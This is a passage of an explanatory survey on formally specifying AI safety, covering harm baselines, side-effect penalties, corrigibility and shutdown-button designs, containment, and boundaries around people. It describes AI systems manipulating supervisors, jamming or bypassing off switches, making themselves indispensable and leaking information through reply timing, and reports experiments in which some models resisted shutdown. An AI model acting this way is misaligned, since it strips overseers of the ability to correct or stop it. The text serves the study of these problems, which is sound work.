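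Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are listed. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, so the car swerves into a fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. If the car's only options were the fence and the collision, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. If the options include alerting Bob, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't claim to resolve the argument. Their definition shows what the two sides disagree about, which is useful in court, but an engineer still has to decide which options to include in the model.

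Newer definitions of harm still depend on a choice of comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions and counts someone as harmed if the action that is better on average gives them a worse outcome than the other would have. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm that an AI system, according to its internal model, expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision.

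Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show what can go wrong if the baseline moves. Their example is a hypothetical tuberculosis clinic with three options, and outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die (1) and the rest keep a latent infection (4).
- With strong antibiotics, half develop an extensively drug-resistant infection (2) and half recover with side effects (5).
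- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths develop a less severe resistant infection (3) and one-sixth recover without side effects (6).

The clinic adopts the strong antibiotics because they leave at most half of the patients worse off than no treatment would. It then switches to the weak antibiotics because they leave at most half worse off than the strong ones would. But the weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A regulator who approved each new version of an AI controller by comparing it with the previous version could make the same mistake.

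The circle disappears if the clinic compares everything with no treatment, so the example counts more against moving the baseline than against counterfactual harm. Sawant and Stensrud instead propose comparing average outcomes. All three options average 3.5, so none is harmful relative to another. Averages always give a consistent ranking, and researchers can measure them in a trial. However, they cannot distinguish treatment A from treatment B, and counterfactuals were introduced to do that.

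### Side effects

Researchers have also tried to limit the damage an AI system does without defining harm. A robot told to fetch a box should not smash a crate of glasses on the way, even if nobody mentioned glasses. Designers could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings instead of listing everything it should leave alone. This requires a baseline to compare the surroundings with and a measure of how much they differ from it.

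Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). Let R(s, x) be how easily the system can get from state s to state x, from 1 if it is already there down to 0 if it can never get there. If the system is in state s and the baseline state is s′, the penalty is

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x)),

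where the sum covers all N states x. The penalty is the average loss of access to other states. Moving a box costs little if the robot can move it back, but breaking the glasses is permanent.

Suppose a model records only whether the robot is on the left or the right, whether the glasses are intact, and whether a worker is alive. It has eight states, and for simplicity, let R be 1 for any state the robot can reach at all. If the robot breaks the glasses, it can never again reach the four states in which they are intact, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it kills the worker, it can no longer reach the four states in which the worker is alive, so the penalty is also 0.5. The designer can give some states more weight than others, but the obvious source for those weights is an idea of harm.

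Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the system a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue, and penalise it for changing how well it *could* pursue them. Its reward for taking action a in state s becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/C) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well it could do on auxiliary goal i from then on, ∅ is doing nothing, and C is a scaling factor. The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Suppose the robot could score 10 on each of five auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and picking up a master key would raise three of those scores to 14. The sum is 12, and if C is the total of 50 that it could score by doing nothing, the penalty is 0.24λ. Relative reachability would charge nothing for the key, because the robot has lost no options by taking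 it.

Both groups tested their methods in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they clearly exposed the problems with each baseline.

The simplest baseline is the **starting state**. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent's only task is to reach a goal square. If the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten it. A warehouse robot with this baseline would have a reason to stop people from doing their jobs.

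An **inaction** baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never done anything. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. But in another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The equivalent in medicine would be to cure a patient and then kill them to keep the death rate where it was. Dalrymple's proposed penalty for making the world diverge from its expected course seems to use this type of baseline, so it would need some protection against the same behaviour.

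Krakovna and colleagues recommended a **stepwise** baseline, which compares the agent's action at each step with doing nothing *from now on*. Turner and colleagues' formula also uses one. Once the vase is safe, the baseline is to leave it alone, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The stepwise baseline solved both gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues found that their agent was cautious but effective even with randomly generated auxiliary goals.

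The stepwise baseline has its own problems, because it includes whatever the agent has already done. Suppose the warehouse robot opens a loading door to fetch a pallet, and rain will ruin the stock if the door stays open. A penalty that covers effects far enough in the future will count opening the door against the robot. But once the door is open, the stock will be ruined if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. Closing it might even count as a side effect.

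Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If the robot is holding up a damaged shelf of glasses and "nothing" means that its motors go slack, then in the baseline the glasses fall and break. The robot could knock them all off while holding the shelf and be no worse than the baseline.

### A do-nothing counterfactual

The May 2026 plan for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme contains a baseline of this kind. Ammann writes that the programme's modelling language should be able to express specifications such as a limit on how likely harm may be, "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Ammann doesn't present this limit as a definition of safety, but it is a natural thing to want, and it has at least two meanings.

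It could limit the *increase* in the probability of a bad outcome:

P(bad | plan) − P(bad | nothing) ≤ ε.

Or it could limit the probability that the plan turns out badly when doing nothing would have turned out well:

P(bad under the plan, but not under nothing) ≤ ε.

Suppose ε is 5%. Both treatments reduce the probability of death by 30 percentage points, so both meet the limit on increasing it. Under the other reading, A scores 0% and B scores 10%, so only A is acceptable. If the verifier has only the trial results, it must assume the worst about how many of the patients who die with treatment would have survived without it, as Richens and colleagues recommend when the causal model is unknown. The worst case is 20% for both treatments, so the verifier would have to reject both.

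Under either reading, the limit becomes weaker when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose an AI controller has been balancing a power grid for months, and there would be a 90% chance of a blackout if it did nothing now. A plan that is certain to cause a blackout increases the probability by only 10 percentage points, and the probability that it causes a blackout that wouldn't have happened otherwise is also 10%. With ε at 10%, the specification permits every plan, so the guarantee is vacuous. Doing nothing becomes more dangerous as people rely more on a system, so a limit that was strict when they installed it may permit almost anything a few years later.

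The engineers could instead compare the plan with what human operators would do under their existing procedures. If those procedures lead to a blackout 1% of the time and ε is also 1%, the plan can have at most a 2% chance of a blackout. This comparison works as long as some operators still know the procedures.

A limit on the probability of harm also doesn't determine how harm is distributed among people. *Quantifying Harm* discusses policies with the same total expected harm, where one is certain to harm a particular person and another gives everybody a small chance of being harmed. Beckers and colleagues point out that people judge these policies very differently, and would also object if a policy harmed 1,000 people who all came from one poor minority. A planner limited only by total expected harm could send every robot down the same aisle, concentrating the risk on the one person who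 works there.

### Fixing the baseline by stipulation

An engineer might not need to settle the choice of baseline in general, because the specification for a particular grid or clinic can state its own, as a drug trial states what its control group receives. Both sides of the dispute about harm more or less endorse this. Richens and colleagues have the user supply the default, and Beckers and colleagues count it as an advantage that people can express disagreements about a case as different defaults. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise expect that systems built for one task can often use a task-specific notion of safety, while general-purpose assistants may need a broad definition of harm.

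The reply works best where the baseline hardly matters, which is when bad outcomes are very rare if the system does nothing. The plan's harm relative to doing nothing is at most P(bad | plan) and at least P(bad | plan) − P(bad | nothing), so these bounds are almost equal when P(bad | nothing) is very small. For example, a parked warehouse robot almost never injures anyone, so limiting the injuries it causes relative to being parked is almost the same as limiting injuries from collisions. The owner may as well use the second limit, which is absolute and needs no counterfactuals. Many of the conservative specifications that proponents like best, such as a minimum distance or a range of frequencies, are also absolute limits.

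In medicine the baseline matters a great deal, but stipulating one can still work because doctors and regulators already compare new treatments with a placebo or standard care. They can also describe the comparison in detail before the trial starts. A new drug has no influence over what standard care consists of, whereas a controller that gradually makes a grid depend on it changes its own baseline. Engineers would therefore have to fix that baseline in advance and not recalculate it each year.

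When people cannot agree on a baseline, requiring the system to pass against all of them as a precaution can rule out every option. In the table of treatments, with a limit of 5%, giving no treatment fails against both A and B, A fails against B, and B fails against both A and no treatment, so the doctor has no permitted option. The owner of the warehouse can always make the rule stricter because parking the robot is a safe fallback, but the doctor has no safe fallback for a sick patient.

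Stipulating the comparison is least convincing for systems that affect what people believe and decide. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine. "Doing nothing" could mean silence, a refusal with a telephone number, or whatever the person would have found by searching the web, and each might lead to a different decision. An engineer can pick one and write a precise specification, but someone who thinks the person was entitled to a frank answer will not accept a guarantee that treats silence as harmless. The same difficulty arises when an AI system reports to the people who can switch it off, because anything it reports will influence their decision, and so will saying nothing.

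## Corrigibility: specifying that an AI defers to people

Part of what people want from a stop button is easy to specify. Suppose the warehouse owner requires a robot's motors to lose power within a second of the supervisor pressing the button. If the radio link delivers the signal within 0.3 seconds and a relay cuts the power within another 0.1, the motors lose power within 0.4 seconds. A verifier can prove this whatever software the robot runs, as long as the software cannot control the link or the relay.

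The owner might also want the robot not to influence whether the supervisor presses the button. Read strictly, this is also precise: the probability of a press must be the same whatever the robot does. But then the supervisor would have to press as often when the robot is working normally as when it is driving at someone, and the button would protect people no better than shutting the robot down at random. The button is useful only if the robot's behaviour influences the supervisor, so a specification has to permit some kinds of influence and forbid others.

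A robot can make its user less likely to press the shutdown button by driving carefully, or by falsely reporting that it has fixed a fault. Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, observes that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resisting it, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. A specification that forbids only the manipulation must define manipulation, and probably also what it takes for the user to decide freely. It must also state whose decision counts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. According to the survey, how to design agents that defer to legitimate authority but still refuse misuse is an unsolved problem.

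Most formal work on corrigibility tries to get by without a definition of manipulation.

### Indifference to the button

The research began with Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. Their informal definition asks a system to tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The system should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and keep itself correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems. They then study a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

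1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

These requirements concern the agent's incentives, so they would not need a definition of manipulation. An agent that gains nothing by changing the chance that someone presses the shutdown button has no reason to manipulate anyone about it. Soares and colleagues reject the more obvious plan of penalising deception, because the penalty would give the agent a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

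Simply rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose that finishing a delivery round is worth 10 to the robot, and that there is a 50% chance the supervisor will press the shutdown button. By giving up 1 of the round's value, the robot can reassure the supervisor and cut the chance to 10%, or alarm the supervisor and raise it to 90%. If shutting down on request is worth 4, leaving the supervisor alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, but reassurance is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the supervisor alone is worth 15, but causing alarm is worth 18.9. The robot leaves the supervisor alone only if shutting down is worth about 10, and the right figure changes whenever the round goes better or worse than expected.

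Utility indifference adjusts the figure automatically. The idea comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined guarding an untrusted AI with explosives and a person holding the detonator. The AI could still take control of the explosives or the person, unless it did not care whether they went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent chooses an action a, and its utility is

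- U_N, the utility of its normal task, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(a), the utility of shutting down plus a correction, if somebody does.

The correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

which makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses. The agent will then pay nothing, however little, to change the probability of a press, and it still shuts down when someone presses.

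However, the correction also compensates the agent for damage it should have avoided. Suppose the robot is writing software for a conveyor belt. If it takes the time to make the belt obey the stop button, its normal task is worth 99, and shutting down is worth 0. If it doesn't, the task is worth 100, but pressing the button leaves the belt running, which is worth −1,000. The correction for the second option is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the robot expects 100 even if someone presses the button. It therefore leaves the belt unstoppable, because 100 is more than 99.

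The agent can also gain by pressing its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the coin must have landed heads if the button isn't pressed, so the formula gives the arm a value of 10.

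*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, which solves the conveyor belt problem. The agent plans both for the button being pressed and for it not being pressed, and treats which one happens as beyond its control. Adding the values for the two cases gives 99 + 0 = 99 for the obedient belt and 100 − 1,000 = −900 for the other. But this agent has no incentive to tell the supervisor that its brakes are wearing out, because it prepares for a press without caring whether the supervisor has good reasons for one.

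That omission relates to a disagreement about what corrigibility should include. If an agent honestly reports a dangerous fault, people may press the shutdown button, and the third requirement gives the agent no incentive to cause that. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the requirement on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage people to shut it down.

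Even defining shutdown, the easy part, becomes harder in a complicated system. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the shutdown button while it is constructing a building. If it stops controlling the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it dismantles what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for days. They assume that the programmers have a definition of shutdown, and admit this is unrealistic.

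### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent lets a human press its off switch but learns nothing from the press. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted the agent to treat a press as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Their robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that is. It can bypass the off switch and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

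Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. The human knows the action's actual value, but the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
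| Defer to a judge who errs a fifth of the time | 8 | −4 | 3.2 |

Deferring even to the fallible judge is best because the human's decision carries information. If the human decided by coin flip whether to press the switch, deferring would be worth −1 and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

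If the robot becomes certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring to the fallible judge only 8, so the robot bypasses the switch. More generally, if p is its probability that the action is good, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring is worth 12p − 4, so the robot bypasses the switch once p exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. With a perfect judge, it would defer at any p below 1 and be indifferent at 1.

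A robot is sometimes right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong will bypass its off switch in the situation people installed it for. Making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants is also a problem, because it then chooses worse actions.

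Later papers confirm that an AI's deference depends heavily on uncertainty. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI with different information, and finds that giving either of them more can make the AI defer less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that regards its goal as settled will treat human intervention as mere interference.

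The game is an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward from what the person does. If it can learn in other ways, it may no longer have a reason to keep the switch. In the example above, a robot that could disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action was good and then decide would expect 6, compared with 3.2 from deferring to the fallible judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

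Uncertainty also doesn't make an AI defer to people if it is uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The setup of the off-switch game also excludes manipulation. The robot can propose its action but cannot choose how to describe it, and the human's opinion of the action does not depend on anything the robot says. A specification based on the game would have to add a model of how a supervisor's decisions relate to what the supervisor wants, including after the supervisor has talked with the robot.

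### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt put the supervisor's judgement into the definition. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking, which could influence whether the user asks it to stop and could also ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the user asks it to stop, it stops, along with any systems it has created. This must hold even in situations where the user would never actually ask.
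- **Vigilance:** the user asks it to stop whenever, given what the user can see and how the system really behaves, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- **Caution:** stopping the system has an expected utility of at least 0, a level chosen as neutral.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the system's expected utility for the user is at least 0. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant user asks the system to stop, and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The system therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, and caution ensures that always stopping has an expected utility of at least 0.

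The caution condition is meant to address systems that make themselves indispensable. If a grid controller has set things up so that switching it off causes a blackout, even a vigilant operator may have no reason to switch it off.

Requiring the user to be vigilant rules out some manipulation. If a system avoids shutdown by getting the user to believe a lie, the user is not vigilant, so the system fails the definition whatever form the lie took. But Carey and Everitt point out that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant user who weighed up both would let it continue. It could even manipulate the user into being vigilant. Carey and Everitt think that ruling out such manipulation would probably require formalising the system's intentions, and they prefer a definition that people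 can test by observing behaviour.

Carey and Everitt also show why a good outcome isn't enough for human control. A chatbot could manipulate its user, work out what the user really wants, and then do the opposite of what the manipulated user asks. It would stop exactly when it should, but it would fail a user whose only wish was for it to do as it was told. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means the system would leave people at least as well off as shutting down would, even if they came to want something else, as long as the change didn't make them less vigilant.

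Vigilance and caution are difficult to specify because both refer to the user's true utility function. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who had that function could tell the system to maximise it and would hardly need a stop button. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the user, or attainable utility preservation to keep the system's effects reversible. Their definition gives these methods a target, but it requires vigilance with probability one, and they expect some existing methods to fail to meet it.

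### Preferences about when to stop

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) showed that the incentives Soares and colleagues worried about arise in a wide range of agents. Its first theorem shows that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to cause a press. A second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A third shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later.

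One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, this means that if the agent has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes training agents that violate this condition. These agents would have preferences between lives of the same length, but none between a shorter life and a longer one, however much either is improved.

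Suppose a robot's only goal is to make paperclips. It expects to make 10 if people shut it down early and 100 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. By giving up one paperclip, it can jam the shutdown button and raise the chance of a long life to 90%. An ordinary maximiser jams the button, because doing so raises the expected number of paperclips from 55 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100) to 90 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99). Thornley's agent ignores how likely each lifespan is. It leaves the button alone because jamming it would mean making 9 paperclips instead of 10 in a short life and 99 instead of 100 in a long one.

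Thornley chose this condition because it is simple. Whether an action resists shutdown depends on complicated human preferences, so an aversion to resisting would be hard to train reliably. A lack of preference between shorter and longer lives requires no concept of manipulation, and it works even for an agent with bad goals. Developers can train this by giving an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

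The simpler condition covers less. It doesn't stop the robot from flattering its supervisor to get enough extra wire for one more paperclip. With that wire, the robot makes 11 paperclips instead of 10 in a short life and 101 instead of 100 in a long one, so it flatters the supervisor even if this also makes the supervisor slower to press the button. Thornley aims only for agents that allow shutdown, and leaves out Soares and colleagues' further demands, such as repairing safety measures. Thornley describes the method as a third line of defence, in case people fail to align an agent or to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

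Another approach is to make shutdown the agent's goal. Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent that can reach its own off button will just press it, so one that escaped human control would shut down instead of causing damage. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that the guarantee in Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) depends on developers no longer building stronger AI once such a system has shut itself down, which no engineer can ensure.

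Thorstad doubts that theorems like Thornley's show that it is hard to make an agent stop before a catastrophe. Thorstad's dog, for example, drops disgusting things it picks up on walks when told to, because it prefers to eat them only if its owner hasn't said no. An agent could also have preferences that depend on what it has been told. It might also care whether it had tampered with its shutdown button, though Thornley's first theorem assumes it does not. This is a reasonable answer for plain commands, but an agent that objects to tampering with its supervisor's decision needs some idea of which conversations count as tampering.

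Experiments show that whether models accept shutdown depends partly on how clearly they are told to comply. In a study discussed by Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Researchers at DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, by continuing to ask for the next task, and the resistance disappeared. At least some of the resistance therefore seems to have come from confusion about how to comply. These models are now old, and nothing serious was at stake in the task. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of agents' earlier work into shutdown tests, so that models can be tested in more varied settings.

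### Ranked rewards

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a reward in its own right. The agent receives five separate rewards, in order of importance:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

It maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait.

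In the off-switch game, a robot that was 90% sure of its action bypassed the fallible human judge, because acting was worth 7 and deferring 6.8. Nayebi's agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. With a weight of 100 on that reward and 1 on the task, waiting scores 106.8 and acting scores −93, before the other rewards are added. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages, however irrational the human is.

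This result defines deference as waiting by stipulation, which doesn't settle what deference is or whether the human's answer is any good. Truthfulness is also defined narrowly. The agent's messages come from a finite language in which each statement is true or false of the current state, and the agent gets a full score if every message it sends is true. A robot that knows its brakes are failing can therefore get a full score by saying nothing, or by mentioning only the nine parts that passed inspection. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution in Carey and Everitt's sense. Nayebi proves that without them, an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm.

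Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to rewards that the agent has learned imperfectly, but only under very demanding conditions. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and let M be the largest total reward possible in one round. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) × M. One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and M includes the fourth weight and three larger ones, so that margin is less than M/4. Therefore 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, and γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward in the next round less than a ninth as much as the same reward now, which would make it useless for long-term planning. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but that also increases M. Thornley's third theorem had already pointed to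 a conflict between patience and shutdownability.

Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. No algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. In the proof, an agent runs a program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict the misbehaviour could also predict whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Engineers could again avoid the problem by using only agents that are easy to verify, but Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to do so.

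Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps instead, and says a verifier can do this efficiently. Test runs alone would not be enough, because an agent might guess a 100-bit code at random and disable its off switch only if the guess was right. No practical number of runs would reveal this behavior.

### Containment instead of deference

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that most of this is about motives, and that a contained system doesn't need deferential motives. A relay outside the robot's control can cut power to the motors whether or not the robot would prefer to keep going. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. That way, nobody has to notice a problem and press a button in time. *The Law of Stop* similarly argues that, because no one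 can assure a stop from inside the agent, the law should rely on permissions and external barriers that don't need the agent's cooperation.

Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A smarter system might find a way around limits that looked solid to the people who set them. A proof that the system cannot touch the relay covers only the routes in the world model, so the objection is more serious the more the system can reach, and weakest for a system that can do little except return a checked answer.

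For a power grid, containment can also solve much of the manipulation problem. Engineers can specify that the controller sends commands only to the grid's equipment, and that the operators who can stop it rely on separate meters. The controller still influences their decision, but only by changing the frequencies and voltages they are supposed to judge it by. This replaces "does not manipulate the operators" with a conservative rule about connections and data, which also forbids much harmless communication, such as useful explanations from the controller.

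The rule doesn't help when the system advises the person who decides whether to keep it running. Proving that each answer is correct and unique would leave the system almost no choice about what to say, but few useful explanations are unique. This could work if the supervisor only asked for the same ten figures every day, in the same order. But if the supervisor asks why one of them has changed, the system has to choose between many true answers, and none of the definitions above identifies which would be manipulative.

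## Agency and goal-directedness: whether a specification must say what an agent is

Formal work on corrigibility covers how an agent should respond to a shutdown button, and takes for granted which part of the world is the agent and which part is the person pressing the button. Someone writing a guaranteed-safe specification may not be able to assume this. The world model includes people, the specification may be meant to protect them, and it may also restrict what goals the AI system can have. Some of this can be done with much less than a definition of agency, though all of it seems to call for one.

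### A pedestrian who may do anything

The easiest way to include people in a world model is to treat their behaviour as nondeterministic, leaving open what they will do, as in the warehouse proof. Such a proof requires some limit on what people can do, but no account of what they want. In traffic, a purely physical limit is not enough.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 3 seconds and 22.5 metres to stop. A pedestrian is standing 3 metres to the side of its path. The specification is passive safety, which requires the car to be at rest if it touches anyone. If the pedestrian may do anything, including crossing those 3 metres in an instant, the verifier can approve only a parked car.

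Now add the assumption that nobody walks faster than 2 metres per second. The pedestrian needs 1.5 seconds to reach the car's path. If the car brakes as soon as the pedestrian moves, it covers

15 × 1.5 − ½ × 5 × 1.5² ≈ 16.9 metres

in that time. A car that was less than 16.9 metres away has already gone past (ignoring its length), and one that was more than 22.5 metres away stops short. Anywhere in between, it can hit the pedestrian while still moving, so the proof fails.

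If the car slowed to 7.5 metres per second, it could stop within 1.5 seconds, before the pedestrian could reach its path. But if the pedestrian is only one metre from the path, the highest speed that can be proved safe falls to 2.5 metres per second. If the model also allows for people who sprint at 6 metres per second, it falls to about 0.8 metres per second, which is slower than walking and too slow for the car to be useful in a town.

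The proof at 15 metres per second holds again if the engineers assume something about behaviour, for example that nobody sets off towards the car's path while the car is less than 25 metres away. The car then has enough room to stop for anyone who does set off. The assumption is usually true because people notice cars and want to live, but the formula contains only positions and distances, so a verifier can use it without a theory of what wanting is.

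It is also sometimes false, because children chase balls and adults look at their phones. Engineers can film streets and count the exceptions to estimate their probability. But the estimate may go out of date, because pedestrians who learn that automated cars always brake may start walking out in front of them.

### A bound on persuasion

In reply to Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology and asked how a specification could stop highly capable AI systems from exploiting that psychology. The commenter also wanted an estimate of what fraction of economically valuable work the proposal would cover if it really was to use such systems only where someone can prove an answer correct and unique.

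Another reader sketched an answer that assumes people are safe from any message of fewer than N bits. The AI may communicate at most one bit per use, and the number of uses is limited to keep the total below N. This has the same form as the bound on walking speed. It restricts only how much information reaches people and doesn't refer to beliefs or desires.

The same reader listed several problems with it. The time or energy the AI takes to answer could carry extra information. Drugs and diseases also affect people's minds, so the physical surroundings need separate proofs. A thousand hostile bits are more dangerous in a minute than over a year, so N has to depend on the period.

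Timing alone could use up the allowance quickly. Suppose the allowance, N, is about 1,000 bits. A system that either gives the one correct answer or declines reveals at most one bit per reply, so it could be asked about a thousand questions. If it could also choose among 1,024 distinguishable delays, each reply would carry up to eleven bits, and the allowance would run out after about ninety questions.

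Nobody knows a good value for N. Researchers can measure walking speed by watching people walk, but measuring N would seem to require experiments with persuaders as capable as those the bound is supposed to cover. Setting N requires knowledge about people that a definition of "agent" would not supply.

### Boundaries around people

A specification that protects people has to represent more than their location. Dalrymple's candidate for the rules in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis relies on boundaries, an idea developed by Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher. A boundary separates an inside from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell and skin does for a person. More loosely, a household or a country also maintains an inside against its surroundings. In Critch's version, a boundary has a passive part, such as a person's eyes and ears, through which the world affects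 the inside, and an active part, such as a person's hands and voice, through which the inside affects the world.

In 2022, Dalrymple imagined using boundaries to define a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees every citizen a baseline of security and does nothing else. Its score would be

min over all citizens i of min(−vᵢ, −rᵢ),

where vᵢ is how badly something violates citizen i's boundary and rᵢ is how far citizen i falls short of a baseline share of natural resources. The best possible score is 0.

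To make "boundary" precise, Dalrymple hoped to use Markov blankets. Let X stand for everything inside a person, Y for everything outside, and B for the variables in between. B is a Markov blanket if

P(X, Y | B) = P(X | B) × P(Y | B).

In other words, once you know B, learning more about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. For example, the temperature of a room affects someone's core temperature through their skin and lungs. If you knew the exact state of both, a thermometer on the wall would tell you nothing further about the core. One could then measure an intrusion as the information that gets past the blanket,

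I(X′; Y | X, B),

where X′ is the inside a moment later.

Rocks and candle flames also have Markov blankets, so this condition does not single out people. In a chain of ten variables where each affects only the next, each of the eight middle variables is a Markov blanket between the variables before it and those after it, so someone still has to say which blankets matter.

Whether the condition holds also depends on how much detail B contains. A knife has to pass through the skin to reach the organs. If B records that there is a knife in the skin, and exactly where, the organs depend on the knife only through B, so the condition still holds during a stabbing. If B records only touch and temperature, a stabbing counts as an intrusion, but swallowing an aspirin may count as one too.

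### Surgery, persuasion and pollution

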